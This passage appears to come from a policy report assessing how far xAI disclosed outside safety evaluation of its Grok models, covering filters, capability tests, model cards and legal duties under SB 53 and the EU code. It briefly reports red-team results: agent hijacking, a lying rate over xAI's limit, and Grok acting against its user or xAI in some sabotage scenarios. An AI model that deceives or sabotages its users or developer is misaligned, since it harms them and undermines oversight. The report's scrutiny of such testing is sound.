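Commitment V doesn't require a safety department, but some of the work, such as building a virology test or attacking a filter for weeks to see whether it breaks, needs specialists with time to do it. Musk's answer fits poorly with xAI's own framework, which assigns particular risks to particular people so that somebody is accountable. He did not dispute that the team had gone, or say who had taken over its work.

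### Filters and dangerous-capability tests

xAI's defenders have their best evidence in what the company built in 2025. It had published no model card for Grok 3. By the end of August it had published cards for two models, and the tests in them were a serious effort for such a small team.

xAI ran six tests of Grok Code Fast 1 for dangerous knowledge and skills in biology, chemistry and hacking. It removed the safeguards first, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and gave the model tools such as search, which it expected to raise the scores. It also reported that the model scored 28.7% on the virology test, against 22.1% for human experts, a result that a company hiding risks might have left out.

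xAI had several layers of protection against misuse of that knowledge. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and placed a reminder of its safety policy at the start of every conversation. A separate filter blocked technical questions relevant to biological and chemical weapons before they reached the model. With the reminder in place, the model answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's refusal test, even when xAI added jailbreaks.

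Read narrowly, Commitment V promises only to become better at managing risk, and this is good evidence that xAI kept that promise in 2025. Four people with good tests may also achieve more than a large team whose advice the company ignores.

The model did worse when it acted as an agent. It complied with 17% of the harmful tasks in one test, and attackers hijacked it 26.9% of the time in another. xAI nevertheless described it as robust to such attacks. xAI published no separate test of the biology and chemistry filter, which matters most for a model that outscores human experts on virology. A low score on the restricted questions would have been some evidence that the filter worked, and xAI's framework made such a score a condition of release, but xAI did not report one for this model.

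## What xAI has said about outside evaluators

xAI has named four outside bodies that advised it on biological and chemical weapons, and one company that ran a safety test on Grok. It has also reported tests by outsiders whom it did not name. But its frameworks and main model cards don't mention anyone outside the company judging whether the framework is adequate, or checking whether xAI follows it. Commitment VIII covers both of those subjects as well as the assessment of models, so xAI has explained part of one subject out of three.

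Outsiders can advise on a test, run one, or audit the company. For the filter meant to stop Grok from helping with bioweapons, an adviser would help xAI decide which questions to block. A tester would put those questions to Grok and count how many got through. An auditor would check that xAI had run the test before release and had held back any model that failed. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a lying rate above the company's own limit, an auditor with access to the results could have objected, but an adviser or a tester would have had no say.

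### Outsiders in the four frameworks

| Subject of Commitment VIII | February 2025 draft | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing models | Outside red teams will attack Grok's safeguards | Four named advisers; unnamed bodies tested hacking ability | No outside body |
| Judging the framework | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Checking adherence | xAI reviews itself | xAI reviews itself | xAI reviews itself |

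xAI made its firmest promise in the draft, where it wrote that it would have "qualified external red teams" attack Grok's safeguards and might pay bounties. It also said it would let trusted outside auditors get answers that Grok refuses to give ordinary users, so that they could study the model's capabilities. By August xAI had dropped the outside attacks and the bounties, and wrote only that it "may selectively allow" auditors such access. The August text mentioned external red teams only as people to whom xAI "may" give unredacted documents, and reading a full description of a safeguard doesn't show whether it works.

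In August xAI also named its advisers for the first time. It credited four bodies with helping to identify the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon:

- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics;
- NIST, the US government's standards agency;
- RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation;
- EBRC, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a non-profit network of researchers in that field.

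The advice shaped xAI's filters, which it built around those critical steps, including getting round controls on dangerous supplies. SecureBio also helped xAI write the restricted questions behind its 1-in-20 limit, so experts helped shape both the safeguard and the test of it. But xAI did not describe what each body recommended, or report that any of them had tried to get past the finished filters. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government, but xAI credited NIST only with help on the critical steps.

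xAI relied on outside testers for its judgement about cyberattacks. It cited "independent third-party assessments" in which its models had to find and exploit many weaknesses in sequence, and reported that they remained below the level of a human professional. This was xAI's stated reason for relying on Grok's basic refusal policy against cyberattacks, while it used special filters for biology and chemistry. A test that justifies doing without a safeguard deserves a fuller account than this. xAI did not disclose who ran it, when, on which models, or how far short of a professional they fell.

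xAI repeated all of this in December, almost word for word. In the June 2026 version it took the outsiders out. One sentence shows the change clearly. In December xAI wrote that it worked with government bodies, non-governmental organisations, private testing firms, other companies and academics to identify the critical steps. In June xAI kept the sentence but cut the list, leaving only that xAI "works to identify" them. It also removed the four advisers' names and the outside hacking tests. Their work may still underlie the filters, but a reader who starts with the June framework would not know that it had taken place.

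A few possible references to outsiders remain. xAI lists expert interviews and panels among the ways it gathers information about a risk, and "human expert red-teaming" among its evidence that a model has reached a threshold. It does not say whether those experts work for xAI.

The removal of the section "Public transparency and third-party review" matters less than the title suggests. In all three 2025 versions, the section listed four kinds of information that xAI might publish: reviews of its own adherence to the framework, benchmark results, figures on how much of its code its models wrote, and surveys of its employees. None of these is a third-party review. The section involved outsiders only by saying that xAI might share unredacted documents with them. That could have led to an outside opinion on the framework, but xAI has not reported sharing anything or receiving an opinion.

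xAI does refer to outside standards, including NIST's framework for managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Using a standard as a reference is different from having an outsider certify that a company meets it, and xAI claims only the former. In June it also cited SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an independent auditor examines a company's security controls over a period of months. This is the nearest thing to an outside audit in any version. It concerns how xAI protects its systems and data, and would not reveal whether xAI had released a model that failed a safety test.

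xAI has always relied on its own people to check adherence. The 2025 versions let employees report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation. That is useful, but employees are not outsiders, and the public would learn of a breach only if xAI or the employee disclosed it.

xAI might reply that the public itself checks Grok. In the August and December 2025 versions it argued that Grok's presence on X exposes the model to open scrutiny and helps xAI find risks quickly. There is something to this, since Commitment VIII includes the public among its outsiders. But such scrutiny begins after release, and ordinary users can't switch off the safeguards to see what lies behind them. xAI itself conceded in the same documents that most people use AI in private, which limits how much outsiders can report.

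### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Nolan described such a report as standard in the industry, and contrasted its absence with Musk's long record of warnings about AI.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, followed six weeks later. It showed that there had been something to report. xAI called the model's expert-level biology its "area of highest concern". With the safeguards off, the version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps scored 71% on the text questions of the virology test, more than three times the human experts' average. People had been using that model for six weeks without any published evidence about its safeguards.

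The card only partly filled the gap. xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", meaning the August versions. It credited much of Grok 4's refusal of harmful requests to a safety reminder in the system prompt but did not say when it added the reminder, so readers can't tell how well protected the July version was.

xAI also mentioned "third-party testing" of Grok 4's hacking ability in the card, with the same conclusion as in the framework of the same date. It did not disclose whether the test took place before release. If it did, xAI had outside evidence in July and kept it back. If it didn't, xAI released its most capable model before it had the outside result on which it later rested its approach to cyberattacks.

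### Evaluators in the later model cards

xAI was not consistent in the cards that followed. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contain no mention of outside evaluators. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does mention them. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), as first published under the name that xAI now trades under, mentions no outside safety tester. They reappear in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

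| Model | Date of card | Outside safety testing | Named tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | Hacking ability | None | Below a human professional |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | None reported | None | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | None reported | None | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Refusals; deception and scheming | None | Not reported |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | None reported | None | None |
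| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Hacking ability; refusals on nuclear and radiological weapons | Scale AI, for the refusals | Agreed with xAI on hacking; 97.9% accuracy on refusals |

xAI wrote that its assessment of hacking risk for Grok 4 Fast was unchanged from Grok 4, so it was still relying on the earlier outside test. That was probably reasonable, because Grok 4 Fast solved 30% of a standard set of hacking challenges, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Grok 4.1 solved 39%. In its December framework, xAI wrote that outsiders had assessed its "current models", but by then it had reported an outside test only of Grok 4.

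The Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast cards mention the UK AI Security Institute because xAI ran its hacking challenges with Inspect, free software that the institute developed. Anyone can download and use Inspect without the institute checking their work. None of the six cards names the institute, METR or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as having tested Grok.

xAI also relied on benchmarks that outsiders wrote, which provides some independence, since anyone can inspect the questions and other laboratories can run them. But Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, co-wrote at least three of the benchmarks in the Grok 4 card: the virology test, MASK, and a test of harmful tasks for agents. He is an expert in the field and there is nothing improper about this. It does mean that someone who advises the company also helped to decide what its tests would measure.

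An error that xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card shows how a second tester could help. xAI had said its refusal test covered six languages, but while testing Grok 4.1 it discovered that the results in its earlier cards came only from the English questions. The near-perfect scores in those cards were therefore no evidence about the other five languages. On the full test, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of plain harmful requests. To its credit, xAI found and published the mistake itself, but an outsider who reran the test could have caught it months earlier.

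The Grok 4.20 card describes the most ambitious outside testing that xAI has reported. xAI gave evaluators an early version of the model. They tested which requests it would refuse, focusing on catastrophic risks, and audited it for deception and scheming (pursuing hidden aims). The audit was well chosen because xAI's MASK limit does not cover this kind of danger.

xAI did not name the outside evaluators or publish their findings. It did publish the results of its own automated audit, in which Grok acted against its user in 14% of scenarios designed to provoke sabotage, and against xAI in 4%. Readers cannot tell whether the outside evaluators found more or less than that. The evaluators also had an early version of the model, while xAI reported its own results on the final one, so even a clean result from them would not have shown how the released model behaves.

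For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators better access. They received an "unrestricted configuration", presumably one without the usual safeguards, which would let them measure abilities that those safeguards would otherwise hide. The company said they "corroborated" its findings on the model's hacking ability. That is hard to interpret, because the evaluators may have rerun the same tests and got similar scores, or they may have designed harder ones. They may also have confirmed the scores without agreeing that the model was safe to release. The company did not disclose who the evaluators were, how long they had, or whether they finished before the release.

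Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, is the only outsider that any of the six cards names as having run a safety test. It used its own benchmark of questions about radiological and nuclear weapons. The disclosure is specific and checkable, but it concerns the weapons that xAI had considered least likely to be a problem.

At the end of the same card, xAI thanked 14 "evaluation partners" by name. Almost all of them had measured how useful Grok is, for example at legal work, coding or designing mechanical parts. xAI did not name the people who tested whether Grok can break into computers. It may have a good reason, since security testers sometimes ask for anonymity and government bodies may not want to appear to endorse a product. Commitment VIII doesn't strictly require names. But xAI could have disclosed what kind of body each tester was, what it tried and what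 it found, without identifying anyone.

*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported xAI's claim that its September model had set a record on HackerBench, which tests whether a model blocks malicious hacking requests. The Grok 4.6 card shows that HackerBench is xAI's own internal benchmark. The record may be genuine, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

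### Legal duties to disclose outside evaluation

California's SB 53 has turned part of Commitment VIII into law. Like the commitment, it imposes a duty to explain. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to describe in their frameworks their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

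xAI's December framework arguably met the first duty, since it described the four advisers, the hacking tests and the possible access for auditors. The June framework doesn't appear to meet it, because xAI no longer explains how it uses third parties for either purpose. SB 53 also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish its justification within 30 days. xAI gave none in the June document, although it could have published one separately.

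The model cards have a mixed record on the second duty. For Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, xAI disclosed that outsiders took part and roughly what they tested, which may be enough because the law requires only a summary. The original Grok 4.5 card has no such statement, so readers can't tell whether xAI used no outside safety testers or didn't mention them. That card may also have been late. The law requires the report before or at the time of deployment, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, six days before the date on the card. xAI did better with the next model, Grok 4.6, whose card has the same date as SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026).

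The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluation, not just an account of it. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security, as xAI did in 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. A company may skip this step only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

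xAI adopted the code's four main areas of risk in the June framework: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also adopted much of the code's list of testing methods, but left out the requirement for independent evaluators. In the Grok 4.6 card it described outside testing in only the first two areas, and in the first of those only for nuclear and radiological weapons.

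This doesn't prove that xAI broke the code. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full reports, which include any outside evaluations or the reasons for not having one. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to manage the risks. The AI Office may therefore know who tested Grok 4.6 and what they found, but a confidential report to a regulator does not fulfil Commitment VIII, which is a promise to tell the public.
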